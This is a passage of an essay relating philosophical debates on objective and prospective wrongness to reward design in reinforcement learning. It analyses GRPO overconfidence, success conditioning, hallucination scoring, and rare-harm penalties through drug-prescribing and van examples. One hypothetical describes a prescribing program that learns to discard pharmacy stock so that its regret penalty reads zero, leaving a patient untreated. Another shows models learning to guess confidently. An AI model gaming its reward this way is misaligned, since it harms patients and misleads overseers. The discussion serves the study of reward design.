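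Graham also explains how an objectivist can make decisions under uncertainty. Suppose a purely selfish person accepts hedonism, the theory that how well off you are depends only on your pleasures and pains. She works out how well off she would be in each possible result of each option, and uses a reasonable decision theory to choose. Hedonism doesn't mention her beliefs or evidence, yet she has clearly used it to decide. A conscientious person can do the same with an objective moral theory. Someone might object that this person also relies on the decision theory, but Graham replies that applying any moral theory takes some further reasoning, if only deductive logic.

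Training by results has a similar division of labour. The developers judge each act by the facts, and averaging the scores over many cases accounts for the uncertainty. On Graham's account, the judgments must also record how wrong an act was.

Hurka, in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, restates Graham's idea as a rule: minimise the expected objective seriousness of the wrong you do. Olsen (2018), in *Subjective Rightness and Minimizing Expected Objective Wrongness*, builds a theory of subjective rightness on a similar rule. Some philosophers would reject the rule because they don't think wrongness comes in degrees. Hurka cites the Stoics, some of whom held that all moral mistakes are equal. A best-act reward also treats all mistakes as equal. Hurka answers the objection by comparing wrongness to being over six feet tall. A person is either over six feet or not, but someone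 who is six feet ten is over by much more than someone who is six feet one. Similarly, an act can be simply wrong and also be wrong by a large or small margin.

Smith (2022), in *Moral Decision Guides*, makes a different objection, that objectivism judges acts only by the facts and so gives no guidance about risk. Graham therefore has to find the advice to give B somewhere else. In a 2010 paper he based it on a "pragmatic ought", which concerns how agents should pursue whatever goals they have. The devil could use the same "ought" in choosing a plague over an earthquake because the plague would cause more suffering. Smith objects that Jill ought to give B even if she has no interest in acting morally, so what she ought to do can't depend on her goals. Graham later tied the "ought" to the goals a person ideally should have. Smith replies that there are many ideals, including financial and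 athletic ones, and that the only one relevant to Jill is moral. If so, the "ought" in "Jill ought to give B" is a moral one.

In training, the gradient bandit algorithm raises whatever score it receives, whether that score rewards good or harmful acts. Any moral merit in the resulting policy comes from what the developers chose to score.

### Penalising regret

Graham's reply is easy to turn into a reward. The developers subtract points according to how far a wrong act fell short, instead of scoring every wrong act 0. The natural measure is regret, the value of the best available act minus the value of the act chosen, given the facts. Hurka calls this way of measuring a wrong act's seriousness the "gap view". If you ought to save ten people from drowning, the gap is four if you save only six because you want to catch a television show, and ten if you save nobody.

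Drug B always has a regret of 100 − 80 = 20. Drug A has a regret of 0 if it cures and 100 − (−1000) = 1,100 if it kills, which averages 550. The same is true of drug C. A program penalized in proportion to regret will therefore learn to give B. But each penalty still depends on facts the program could not have known, and only the act that was in fact best receives no penalty.

This agreement with expected value is no accident. As before, v(a, s) is the value of act a given the hidden fact s. Let v*(s) be the value of the best available act given s. The regret of a is v*(s) − v(a, s), so its average over all the cases with record x is

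E[v*(s) | x] − E[v(a, s) | x]

The first term is the average value of the best act, which is the same whichever act the program takes because it depends only on the hidden facts. The second term is the act's expected value. Subtracting each act's expected value from the same number reverses the ranking, so the act with the lowest expected regret always has the highest expected value. In the drug case the common number is 100, which gives an expected regret of 100 − 80 = 20 for B and 100 − (−450) = 550 for A or C. On Zimmerman's milder values the common number is 50, and the expected regrets are 10 for B and 75 for A or C.

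The best act's value may vary from case to case, as long as the program's choice does not affect it. For example, some patients could have been cured completely and others helped only slightly.

Regret also makes the blood test worthwhile again, because testing and then giving the cure has a regret of 5, compared with 20 for B. However, developers can get the same policy with less information by scoring the value of each result. That value depends only on what happened to the patient, whereas calculating regret also requires knowing what the other drugs would have done.

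The identity also provides a reply to Mason, who writes that in Jackson's example, doing what is prospectively best is not a way of getting as close as possible to what is best. If distance from the best is measured by regret, giving B does get as close as possible on average, because it has the smallest expected shortfall even though it never achieves the best result.

### Is Graham's view prospectivism under another name?

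Zimmerman has argued that Graham's objectivism differs from his own prospectivism only in terminology. Smith has similarly argued that either Graham's theory gives different advice from Zimmerman's, and that advice is implausible, or it gives the same advice and is no serious challenge to Zimmerman.

The regret identity shows how close the two views can be. Suppose Graham measures the seriousness of a wrong by regret and holds that a conscientious person minimises expected regret. Then, given the same values and probabilities, his theory recommends the act with the highest expected value in any single decision, however complicated.

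Graham could give different advice if he attached some importance to acting rightly for its own sake. In a milder version of the drug case, the right drug is worth 100, the wrong one 50 and B 80, so drugs A and C average 75. If the developers add a bonus of more than 10 points for choosing the best act, A and C score higher than B on average. A doctor who reasoned this way would give her patients worse prospects in order to be right more often. In Jill's original case the bonus would have to exceed 1,060 points, so only someone who cared a great deal about being right would gamble there, but a small bonus is enough to change closer decisions.

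Graham can reasonably accept the other half of the dilemma. Zimmerman charged that an objectivist can't explain why a conscientious doctor gives B. An objectivist who gives the same advice as Zimmerman, for her own reasons, has answered that charge. Graham and Zimmerman would still disagree about whether Jill acts wrongly in giving B, and so about whether wrongness depends on facts beyond her evidence.

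*What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?*, a 2021 blog post about Graham's book, doubts that much else is in dispute. According to the post, a conscientious person ultimately cares about something objective that comes in degrees, and she should decide by asking which act has the best prospects of achieving it. Objectivists stress the first claim and subjectivists the second, but the two are compatible. Penalising an agent for regret during training combines them, because the penalty measures what ultimately matters by the facts and favours the policy a prospectivist would recommend.

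### When a graded penalty fails

A penalty that comes in degrees does not always have this effect. Hurka contrasts the gap view with an "absolute strength" view, on which the seriousness of a wrong depends only on the strength of the duty it violates. Suppose Jill's one duty is to do John as much good as she can, and its strength is the 100 points she could have achieved. Any drug but the best one incurs a penalty of 100. B always incurs it, while A and C each incur it half the time, for an average of 50. The program gambles again, because this penalty is the best-act reward on a different scale.

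Hurka rejects the absolute strength view for duties to do good, since it treats saving six people out of ten as no better than saving none. He finds it more plausible for duties such as the duty not to kill. He suggests that a surgeon who kills one person and uses the organs to save five acts about as wrongly as if the five had not been saved. Developers who agree might want a separate penalty for killing.

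Dividing regret by the value of the best act can also change the policy. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In the first, act X is worth 2 and act Y is worth 1. In the second, X is worth 6 and Y is worth 10. Y has the higher expected value, 5.5 against 4. But Y falls short of the best act by 50% in the first case, while X falls short by 40% in the second, so X has the lower average proportional regret, 20% against 25%. Hurka dismisses proportional measures on similar grounds, because they make giving someone one sweet instead of two a worse wrong than saving six lives instead of ten.

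Ordinary regret fails in a different way when the agent can influence which acts will be available later. *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* raises a version of this problem for anyone whose ultimate aim is to act rightly. Suppose you will soon be able to help a lot, help a little or do nothing, and you expect to help only a little, which would be wrong. Then you learn that you may lose both chances to help, through no fault of your own. If that happens, you will do nothing, but you won't have acted wrongly. Unlike a decent person, someone who cared only about avoiding wrongdoing would welcome this news.

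A program could learn to cause such losses. Suppose it both prescribes drugs and manages the pharmacy, and the developers calculate its regret separately for each prescription, using only the drugs in stock. If it throws out A and C, B becomes the best available drug, with a regret of 0 instead of 20. If it throws out B as well, it can leave John permanently ill and still have a regret of 0. A best-act reward has the same flaw, since the program scores 1 whenever no better option is left.

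The proof does not cover this case because it assumes that the program's choices can't change the value of the best act. Developers could repair the penalty by comparing the final result with the best one achievable before the program threw anything away. They could also score the value of the result directly, which gives 80 for B and 0 for leaving John untreated, whatever is in the pharmacy.

### Rewards come in degrees and rightness does not

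Best-act reward and regret depend on the same facts about which drug would have cured John, but they train opposite habits because their scores take different forms. A distinction from the philosophical study of normative concepts in general helps explain this difference, and *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik) applies it to reinforcement learning.

Evaluative categories, such as good and bad, come in degrees. One act can be better than another, and some acts are neutral. Knoks and Slavkovik adopt the standard view that deontic categories, such as right, wrong, required and forbidden, do not come in degrees. They argue that because a reward is a quantity, we should interpret a positive reward as an amount of goodness and a negative one as an amount of badness, rather than as verdicts of right and wrong.

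For Knoks and Slavkovik, an act is right if it is part of the optimal policy, the one with the highest total reward. An act can therefore be bad when judged by its own reward and still be right. When Mariko misses with her quick method of killing fish, she scores −1, but the method is still part of her best policy. Conversely, a program that gives John drug A and happens to cure him earns 100 points for an act outside the best policy.

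Knoks and Slavkovik's account suggests what goes wrong with best-act rewards, though they do not discuss these rewards or the dispute between Zimmerman and Graham. Training needs a measure of how good an act is, but a best-act reward gives only a deontic verdict. Averaging the verdicts produces quantities, such as ½ for A and 0 for B, but these measure how often an act is right, and no later step in training can recover how much good or harm it did. The 2021 blog post similarly warns that the word "wrong" can mislead. Because we don't usually think of wrongness in degrees, it is easy to assume that an objectivist should maximise her chance of acting rightly. The post recommends speaking of how "preferable" an act is.

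Not everyone accepts that rightness is all or nothing. Mason prefers to speak of "ought-to-be-doneness", which allows that some things ought to be done more than others. A reward based on her scale could be as informative for training as one based on goodness, as long as it preserved the distances between acts.

Knoks and Slavkovik point out, however, that a single number allows an act to be good or bad in only one respect. Going for a run is unpleasant but good for your health, and one score can't show both. The regret calculation in the drug case assumes that someone has already put relief from a skin complaint and the loss of a life on the same scale. If the developers get that comparison badly wrong, minimising regret will reproduce the mistake.

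Some moral theories may not rank wrong acts as better or worse than one another. Mason considers an absolute duty to honour one's parents. Suppose one act would slightly dishonour them, while of two others, one would honour them and the other would dishonour them terribly, but you can't tell which is which. Mason argues that someone who believes only in the absolute duty can't recommend the slight dishonour as second best, because the theory gives no basis for ranking it above any other failure. Rewarding only the best act would represent that theory accurately.

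An answer to a mathematics problem is either correct or not, but a language model that doesn't know the answer can also say so. Under the usual right-or-wrong score, saying so earns 0, as drug B does.

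## Training methods that reward luck

A language model that guesses a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 attempts. Under right-or-wrong scoring, the guess scores 1/365 of a point on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so training favours the guess. Such scoring also leaves out how much worse a bad mistake is than a cautious answer, which the prescribing program needed to learn to give drug B. Several other popular methods also stop an agent from learning what its choices are worth on average, even when the developers record every result correctly.

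### Guessing and admitting ignorance

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They compare language models to students sitting an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a blank. If two models know the same things, but one says when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will get the higher mark.

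Most of the field's tests give no credit for expressing uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited examples, including GPQA, SWE-bench and HLE. Developers who compete on these tests have a reason to produce models that guess, and the standard right-or-wrong reward also encourages guessing during training. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main tests are scored. They think adding a few more tests for hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods stated with confidence, would not be enough.

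The new scoring needs a value for "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0, and "I don't know" c points. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average, so the model should answer only when p is more than c. A penalty for mistakes has the same effect. If a wrong answer loses k points and "I don't know" scores 0, answering earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is more than k/(1 + k). Answering is therefore worthwhile when p is above 50% with a 1-point penalty, or above 90% with a 9-point penalty.

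In the drug case, a cure is 20 points better than giving B, and a death is 1,080 points worse. The right penalty is therefore 54 times the gain, which sets the threshold at 54/55, or about 98%, the same as in the expected-value calculation. Developers could get the same policy by scoring a cure 1, a death 0 and partial relief 0.98. Both methods use an outcome-based reward, so nobody has to judge the program's reasoning. But the right credit depends on the stakes, and a wrong quiz answer does far less harm than a wrong dose. Using a single figure for every question would make a model too cautious on some and not cautious enough on others.

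Developers can avoid choosing a credit if they reward the model for stating how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give both an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Their reward is

y − (q − y)²

The first term is the usual right-or-wrong score, and the second subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence, q. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q equals p, where it is p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right. If that probability is 60%, the average reward is 0.36 for stating 60% and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 for claiming certainty.

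Damani and colleagues point out that some proper scoring rules would not work here. The logarithmic score, for instance, penalizes confident mistakes without limit. If it replaced the Brier term, an answer with an even chance of being right and a stated confidence of 0.5 would average 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19. The model would do better to give a deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0, which would score 0.

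The combined reward was tested on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with 20,000 questions from the HotpotQA dataset. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, and one or both of those paragraphs were removed from two-thirds of the examples. Right-or-wrong training produced 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, while the combined reward produced 62.1% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.03. On mathematics problems, the combined reward cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. When the HotpotQA models were tested on six other sets of questions, right-or-wrong training had raised the calibration error from 0.40 before training to 0.46, while the combined reward had lowered it to 0.21.

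This reward still favours answering, because even a poor guess earns p² on average, which is more than zero. In the drug case the program would name A or C as the cure and state 50% confidence. A doctor who read that would give B. The program only has to report its chance of being right accurately, and someone who knows the stakes can make the decision.

A wrong answer can also earn a point by luck if the checker mistakenly accepts it. Checkers also reject right answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which more than 38% of the answers rejected by a rule-based checker were correct. If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones at random, a right answer earns 0.8 points on average and a wrong one earns 0.1. Training with errors like these still favours right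 answers, but it makes guessing more attractive. A model that has no idea of the answer averages at least 0.1 points by guessing, and earns nothing by saying "I don't know" if the checker never accepts that response.

Cai and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the rate of false acceptances from each score and dividing the result by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. With the rates above, an accepted answer scores 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and a rejected one about −0.14, so right answers again average 1 and wrong ones 0. In their mathematics experiments, this correction and a related one worked almost as well as training with a perfect checker. They had to choose carefully where to apply the correction, because a step in their training algorithm would otherwise have cancelled it.

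### Dividing by the spread of a group

The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which developers often use to train language models to reason. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer receives a reward. GRPO then calculates an "advantage" for each answer, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers that answer's probability:

advantage = (reward − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

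The standard deviation measures the spread of the group's rewards, and a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If the rewards take only two values, the advantages are the same whatever those values are, which is why Cai and colleagues' correction would have had no effect.

Bereket and Leskovec found that the division in GRPO does more harm when the result is partly a matter of chance. In their experiment with 20 categories of artificial questions, the model could state any whole percentage from 1 to 99. Its reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. This is a proper scoring rule, but with GRPO the model learned to say 99% for every category with a true rate above one half and 1% for every category below it. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division.

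They then trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict the results of real laboratory experiments. Each question asked how likely it was that suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of activity in a cell. On new genes, GRPO gave a calibration error of 0.292, which fell to 0.036 when they removed the division by the standard deviation. PPO and RLOO, two other standard algorithms that don't use this division, gave errors of about 0.04.

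Every method was 75% accurate on the artificial data and 67% or 68% accurate on the gene experiments. Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, so forecasts of 60% and 99% count the same. A developer who monitored only accuracy would not notice the problem.

To see how the division causes it, suppose an event has a true probability of 60%, and half the forecasts in a group are 60% while the other half are 80%. The table gives the advantage of the 80% forecast.

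| Advantage of the 80% forecast | If the event happens | If it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the division | +0.14 | −0.35 | −0.05 |
| With the division | +1 | −1 | +0.2 |

Without the division, the higher forecast loses more when it is wrong than it gains when it is right, so training makes that forecast less likely. The division makes the gain and the loss equal. The average then depends only on how often the higher forecast is the better one, which is 60% of the time, so the logarithmic score in effect becomes a best-act reward.

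When the group contains many different forecasts, dividing by the spread of the rewards does not make gains and losses exactly equal, but Bereket and Leskovec show that it still shifts the balance between them. Once most forecasts are above 50%, the rewards are more spread out when the event doesn't happen than when it does. Dividing by that larger spread shrinks the penalties for overconfidence more than the gains from it. Forecasts therefore rise, which increases the difference in spread and makes the distortion worse.

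Suppose A's true chance of being the cure is 60%, but a program trained in this way reports 99%. A then appears to be worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1000 = 89, which is more than B's 80, but it is really worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 1000 = −340. If Jill trusted the report, she would give A and kill 40 patients in every hundred.

A program that prescribes drugs without stating any probabilities could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it has already stopped giving C, and the developers know what A and B would do to each patient. They have it prescribe many times for each patient, and half its prescriptions are A and half are B. A does better than B by 20 points for 60% of patients and worse by 1,080 points for the other 40%. After the division, A's advantage is +1 for the first group and −1 for the second. The average is +0.2, so the program learns to give A.

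All the prescriptions in that group share the same hidden fact, so they are lucky or unlucky together. If each instead went to a different patient with the same record, a large group would nearly always include both cures and deaths. The spread within a group would then hardly change from one group to the next, and dividing by it would leave B ahead.

Dropping the division solves the problem. Bereket and Leskovec note that Liu and colleagues had already recommended this because the division also biases training according to each question's difficulty. The overconfidence therefore came from the algorithm, since outcome-based reward produced well-calibrated forecasts with the same questions, results and scoring rule once the division was removed. Bereket and Leskovec add that good forecasts do not necessarily mean that the model reasoned rigorously about uncertainty in the text it wrote before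 answering.

### Copying successful attempts

In another group of methods, developers collect many attempts, keep those with successful results and train the model to imitate them. Russo (2026) calls this success conditioning in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. Uesato and colleagues did this with their model's correct solutions.

Suppose a hospital has records of 300 patients like John, 100 for each drug. Drugs A and C each cured 50 patients and killed 50, while B partly relieved all 100. If success means a complete cure, keeping only the successful records leaves 50 for A, 50 for C and none for B, and removes the deaths from the data. A program that imitates the remaining records will give A or C at random and kill half its patients, and more records would not change that.

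A related method keeps all the records but labels each with its result. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer (2021), which learns to predict which action an agent took, given the situation and the total reward, or "return", that followed. To use it, developers request a particular return, and it produces the kind of action that came before such returns in the data. If they request 100 from the prescribing program, it will give A or C, but if they request 80, it will always give B, because no other drug ever led to 80. To get B reliably, they would have to know in advance that 80 is the most they can safely request. But according to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), developers generally set the initial target above the highest return theoretically possible, though a target that is much too high or too low worsens performance.

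*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrates the problem using a simple gambling game with three options. A large gamble is equally likely to win 5 or lose 15, a small gamble is equally likely to win 1 or lose 6, and a safe option always pays 1. The training data come from an agent that chose among them at random.

| Return requested | What the trained agent does | Average return |
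|---|---|---|
| 5 | Takes the large gamble | −5 |
| 1 | Takes the safe option two-thirds of the time and the small gamble one-third | −0.17 |
| −6 | Takes the small gamble | −2.5 |
| −15 | Takes the large gamble | −5 |

Even with unlimited data, no requested return makes the agent choose the safe option every time. Requesting the best possible return produces exactly the same behaviour as requesting the worst, because both returns came from the large gamble.

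Their remedy, a method called ESPER, sorts the records into clusters, labels each record with its cluster's average return instead of its own, and trains the agent on those labels. One network assigns the clusters, and another predicts how the environment will respond to each action. The first network learns to assign clusters that do not help the second one's predictions, so a cluster can't consist only of lucky records. In the gambling game, each cluster could contain all the records of one option. In the hospital's data, every patient who received A would get the label −450, including the 50 whom it cured, and those who received B would get 80. An agent asked for 80, now the highest label, would choose B.

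ESPER reached the maximum average return of 1 in the gambling game, while the best result from conditioning on actual returns was −0.02. It also did better at Connect Four against a partly random opponent (0.99 compared with 0.80, where 1 is the maximum) and at the puzzle game 2048 (0.81 compared with 0.57). *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) proposes a different remedy based on a similar idea, which is to train the policy to control only its own actions and not the luck that follows them. This method also outperformed ordinary return-conditioning in highly random environments.

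ESPER's labels are closer to a prospectivist's judgments than to an objectivist's, since a cure and a death get the same label if they followed the same choice on the same evidence. But the labels come entirely from results, without a judge having to say which choices were reasonable.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a similar mistake in control as inference, a theory that treats the agent's success as an observed fact and infers which actions probably led to it. Each result v receives a weight of exp(v/τ), where the "temperature" τ sets how strongly the best results dominate. With τ at 10, drug A has an average weight of ½ × e¹⁰ + ½ × e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 11,000, and so does C. Drug B has a weight of e⁸, or about 3,000. If all three drugs start out equally likely, the inferred policy gives B only 12% of the time. According to the survey, exact inference makes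 the agent risk-seeking because it implicitly assumes that the agent can influence chance events. The usual correction is to hold the true odds fixed and let the inference change only the agent's actions.

Success conditioning can favour B if the developers define success differently. If they count any result above 75 as a success, the hospital has 200 successful records, and half of them show B. If they raise the cut-off to 90, none of the successful records show B. Russo illustrates the effect of the cut-off with 100 options. One reliably yields about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but often yield close to 0 or close to 1. A fairly high cut-off worked well because only the reliable option regularly exceeded it. When the cut-off was too high, the policy shifted toward the volatile options and became worse than the starting policy.

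Russo also gives a definition of success that preserves the original goal. Developers rescale the results to run from 0 to 1, then label each record a success at random, with a probability equal to its rescaled result. Death becomes 0, a cure 1 and partial relief about 0.98. Of the hospital's 300 records, about 198 would count as successes, and B was prescribed in about 98 of those. Imitating the successes raises B's share of prescriptions from a third to nearly half. If the hospital repeated the process with fresh records from each new policy, B's share would be about 99.8% after ten rounds.

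Russo proved that a round of success conditioning with such labels never makes the policy worse, though it may hardly improve it. If one option succeeds 50.5% of the time and another 49.5%, a single round starting from equal shares closes only 1% of the gap between the starting policy and the best one. Brun and Sun (2026) proved in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that repeated rounds eventually reach the best policy, if that policy uses only actions the starting policy sometimes took. An action that starts with a probability of 0 stays there, because there are no records of it to copy.

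Russo points out that text generation involves less of this kind of luck, because adding a given word to a given text always produces the same longer text. The Decision Transformer's problem with gambles therefore does not directly apply to a model that writes solutions to mathematics problems. Such a model can still reach a correct answer through a faulty step, as in the face-mask problem, and success conditioning will train it to repeat that step.

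### Copying an expert who knows more

Developers often begin by training a program to imitate an expert. If the expert can see a fact that the program can't, the program may learn to gamble even though the expert never does.

A program could be trained on the prescriptions of a specialist who knows each patient's blood type, which determines whether A or C is the cure. The specialist always gives the right drug, and every patient recovers. But the program's records omit blood type. Among patients with John's record, the specialist gave A to half and C to half, and nothing in the record predicts which. The most accurate imitation is therefore to give each drug with a probability of one half.

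The specialist also has no reason to order the blood test, which subtracts 5 points and would reveal nothing new. No prescription in the training data follows a test, so the program does not learn to order one. This is the most serious omission, because the test is the best choice for anyone who has only the record.

| What the program does | Average value | Deaths per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
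| Copies the specialist, giving A or C at random | −450 | 50 |
| Gives B | 80 | 0 |
| Orders the test, then gives the cure | 95 | 0 |

The specialist acts rightly by both the fact-relative and evidence-relative standards, since the drug is the best one and the evidence shows it. The program makes the same prescriptions on weaker evidence, so it is always reckless by the evidence-relative standard and is right by the fact-relative standard only when it is lucky. Filtering the data by results would not help, because all of the specialist's patients recovered.

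Language models may acquire some of their overconfidence in this way, since they first learn by imitating human writing. Someone who writes down a birthday usually knows it. A model trained to continue such text can learn to state a date without the knowledge that justified the writer in stating it. Kalai and colleagues show by a statistical argument that models trained on text make errors even if the text contains none. They expect the most errors on arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training.

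The simplest fix is to hide the blood type from the specialist too. A competent specialist with only John's record would order the test, and the program could safely copy that. Alternatively, the developers could let the program practise after the imitation stage and score it by the value of each result. The program would then learn to order the test, but only if it sometimes tried ordering it during practice. A perfect copy of the specialist would never order it, and by Brun and Sun's theorem, repeated success conditioning would leave that copy choosing between A and C forever.

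A neural network rarely gives any action a probability of exactly 0. If the copy orders the test for one patient in a thousand and then gives the right drug, then with Russo's random labels the share of patients tested would nearly double in each of the early rounds and pass one half in the eleventh. By then the program would have killed several patients for every one it had tested in the first rounds, so developers would want to do this training on simulated patients.

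## Rare harms, near misses and capped penalties

An algorithm that averages results correctly can still average only the results that have occurred. Suppose a program manages a fleet of delivery vans. Before each trip it can have the van's brakes checked, which scores 0, or skip the check, which saves time and scores 1. The van kills a child on one unchecked trip in 10,000, and the program then loses 100,000 points. Skipping the check is therefore worth 1 − 10 = −9 points a trip on average. But about 90% of training runs with 1,000 unchecked trips (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) will have no accident. In those runs skipping the check earns a point every time, so the program learns to skip it. It would take about 7,000 unchecked trips to have an even chance of at least one accident, and about 30,000 to have a 95% chance.

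The remaining runs make skipping the check look worse than it is. One accident in 1,000 trips gives an average of about −99 points, eleven times worse than the true figure. The program still learns to check, which is the right habit here. But if accidents happened once in a million trips, skipping the check would average 0.9 points and be the better choice on these values. About one run in 1,000 would still include an accident, and the program would wrongly learn from it to check. Tomasik's worry about too few trials therefore applies to excessive caution as well as to recklessness.

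People have a similar difficulty. When they decide from experience, they tend to give rare events too little weight, which *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) describes as a robust finding from psychology.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how often small language models had to encounter a rare success before outcome-based reward trained them to repeat it. In their game, a key usually opens a locked chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. The key can also fail on an unchanged lock, and the two failures look the same. The models attempted each puzzle several times, and the algorithm compared those attempts with one another. A model could learn to switch tools from these comparisons only if it switched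 and won in at least one of the attempts.

The researchers calculated in advance the expected number of such groups in each training run. One in ten runs learned to switch when that number was about 10, half when it was about 35, and nine in ten when it was about 80. When the switch appeared in at most 1 of every 232 relevant decisions in the models' earlier training data, none of 90 runs learned it. Training even made switching rarer, because it kept rewarding the key. With four to eight times as much training at the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch.

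Checking the brakes is harder to learn in one respect, because the check only improves the score on a trip that would otherwise have ended in an accident, however often the program tries it. If the program also needed 35 instructive groups, and only one group in 10,000 was instructive, it would need 350,000 groups, whereas one of the standard runs with groups of four had 25,600. The comparison is rough, because the threshold of 35 is specific to that game, where a win scores 1. A single loss of 100,000 points could have a much larger effect.

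### Two drivers with bad brakes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes two otherwise conscientious drivers who forget to have their brakes checked. Both cars' brakes fail, but only one driver has a child in his path. Most of us would blame that driver more, though the only difference between the two was outside their control. This conflicts with the plausible principle that we should assess people morally only for what they control. The same problem arises in law. Courts in the United States punish murder more severely than attempted murder, while the Model Penal Code prescribes equal punishment for at least some attempts and completed crimes.

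Zimmerman holds that the unlucky driver is responsible for more, namely a death, but is no more blameworthy. The drivers were equally reckless by the evidence-relative standard, but the lucky driver did nothing wrong by the fact-relative standard if the check would only have taken up his time. An outcome-based reward differs by 100,000 points between the two drivers.

Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, argue that some reckless driving is as bad as manslaughter even when nobody dies. But treating the two equally doesn't settle how large the penalty should be. If the van program lost 100,000 points every time it skipped a check, it would check the brakes even when the risk was one in a million. A penalty equal to the expected harm, 10 points in the original example, is the same whether or not harm occurs and doesn't make the program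 too cautious.

Luck in a short training run also affects what the program does afterwards. Thomas Nagel distinguished luck in outcomes from "constitutive" luck, which is luck in one's traits. Suppose developers train two copies of the van program for 1,000 trips each, and only one copy has an accident. That copy learns to check the brakes, and the other learns to skip the check. Luck in outcomes has become constitutive luck, because the two programs have different policies.

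### Hiding risk in rare losses

The van program skips the check because nothing in its training revealed the danger. A person who knows about such a danger may have a reason to hide it. In Taleb and Sandis's model, a manager receives a share of the profit in each good period and pays nothing toward losses. A large loss ends the arrangement, but the manager keeps what he has already earned. His expected pay is roughly his share, times the average profit in a good period, times the expected number of good periods before the first bad one. That number is F/(1 − F), where F is the probability of a good period.

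This formula does not include the size of the loss. Suppose the manager's share is 10%. One strategy gains 1 in 90% of periods and loses 1 in the rest, so it earns the client an average of 0.8 a period before fees. The manager can expect nine good periods and total pay of 0.9. A second strategy has the same odds and payoffs as skipping the brake check. It costs the client an average of 9 a period, but the manager can expect 9,999 good periods and total pay of about 1,000, if he can continue for long enough. A manager who cares only about his pay will choose the second strategy.

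Success can also increase the eventual damage, because clients give more money to a manager with a good record. Developers would do something similar if they gave the van program more vans after each month without an accident.

As a remedy, Taleb and Sandis propose that anyone whose actions might harm others should be exposed to some of the damage. They cite Hammurabi's code, under which a builder was put to death if his house collapsed and killed its owner. Exposure deters people who know the risk and removes those who take bad risks anyway, as when a dangerous driver eventually crashes and can no longer endanger others.

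A program in training can be exposed to a harm only through a lower reward when the harm occurs. The van program already loses the full 100,000 points for an accident, and it still learns to skip the check in 90% of short runs. Hammurabi's builder knew the penalty before he started building, but the van program has to learn about it from an accident, and it receives no more rewards or penalties once training ends. A language model could read about a penalty in its instructions, but whether that deterred it would depend on its earlier training.

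Removal has some effect, because developers can withdraw every copy of a program after one accident. But the copies share a fault. A thousand vans each making ten trips a day complete 10,000 trips, which gives a 63% chance of at least one accident that day. If the developers then train a replacement in the same way for 1,000 trips, it will probably skip the check too. Selection during training can even favour the fault, because developers who train ten programs and keep the highest scorer will almost certainly keep one that skips the check and has been lucky.

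The remedy makes more sense for the developers themselves, who can lose money and can change how they train the program.

Taleb and Sandis also claim that exposure makes the dispute among objectivists, subjectivists and prospectivists irrelevant in practice, but the drug case suggests otherwise. If Jill would die along with John, she would have a strong reason to choose well, but she would still need to know whether that meant seeking the best drug or the best prospects. Taleb and Sandis reason much as a prospectivist would when they discuss repeated risks. If one act in 1,000 of some type ends in tragedy, they say, nobody may perform thousands of them on the grounds that each is probably safe. A thousand such acts have a 63% chance of causing at least one tragedy, which is a reason to condemn the habit before anyone knows the results.

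### When losses have a floor

A limit on penalties can make an agent reckless even if it sees every possible result many times. If the partial cure for Jill's patient is worth 40 instead of 80, drug B is still far better than drugs A and C, which average −450. But if the developers set a floor of 0 on the reward, a death scores 0 instead of −1000. A and C then score ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50 on average, compared with 40 for B, so the program learns to choose A or C. Changing the value of a death to −10,000 would make no difference with that floor in place. The developers would have to lower the floor below −20 for B to score higher.

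The floor on penalties must be much lower for rare harms. If the van program can lose no more than 1,000 points on a trip, skipping the brake check appears to be worth about 0.9 points. The program would learn to check the brakes only if the floor were below about −10,000.

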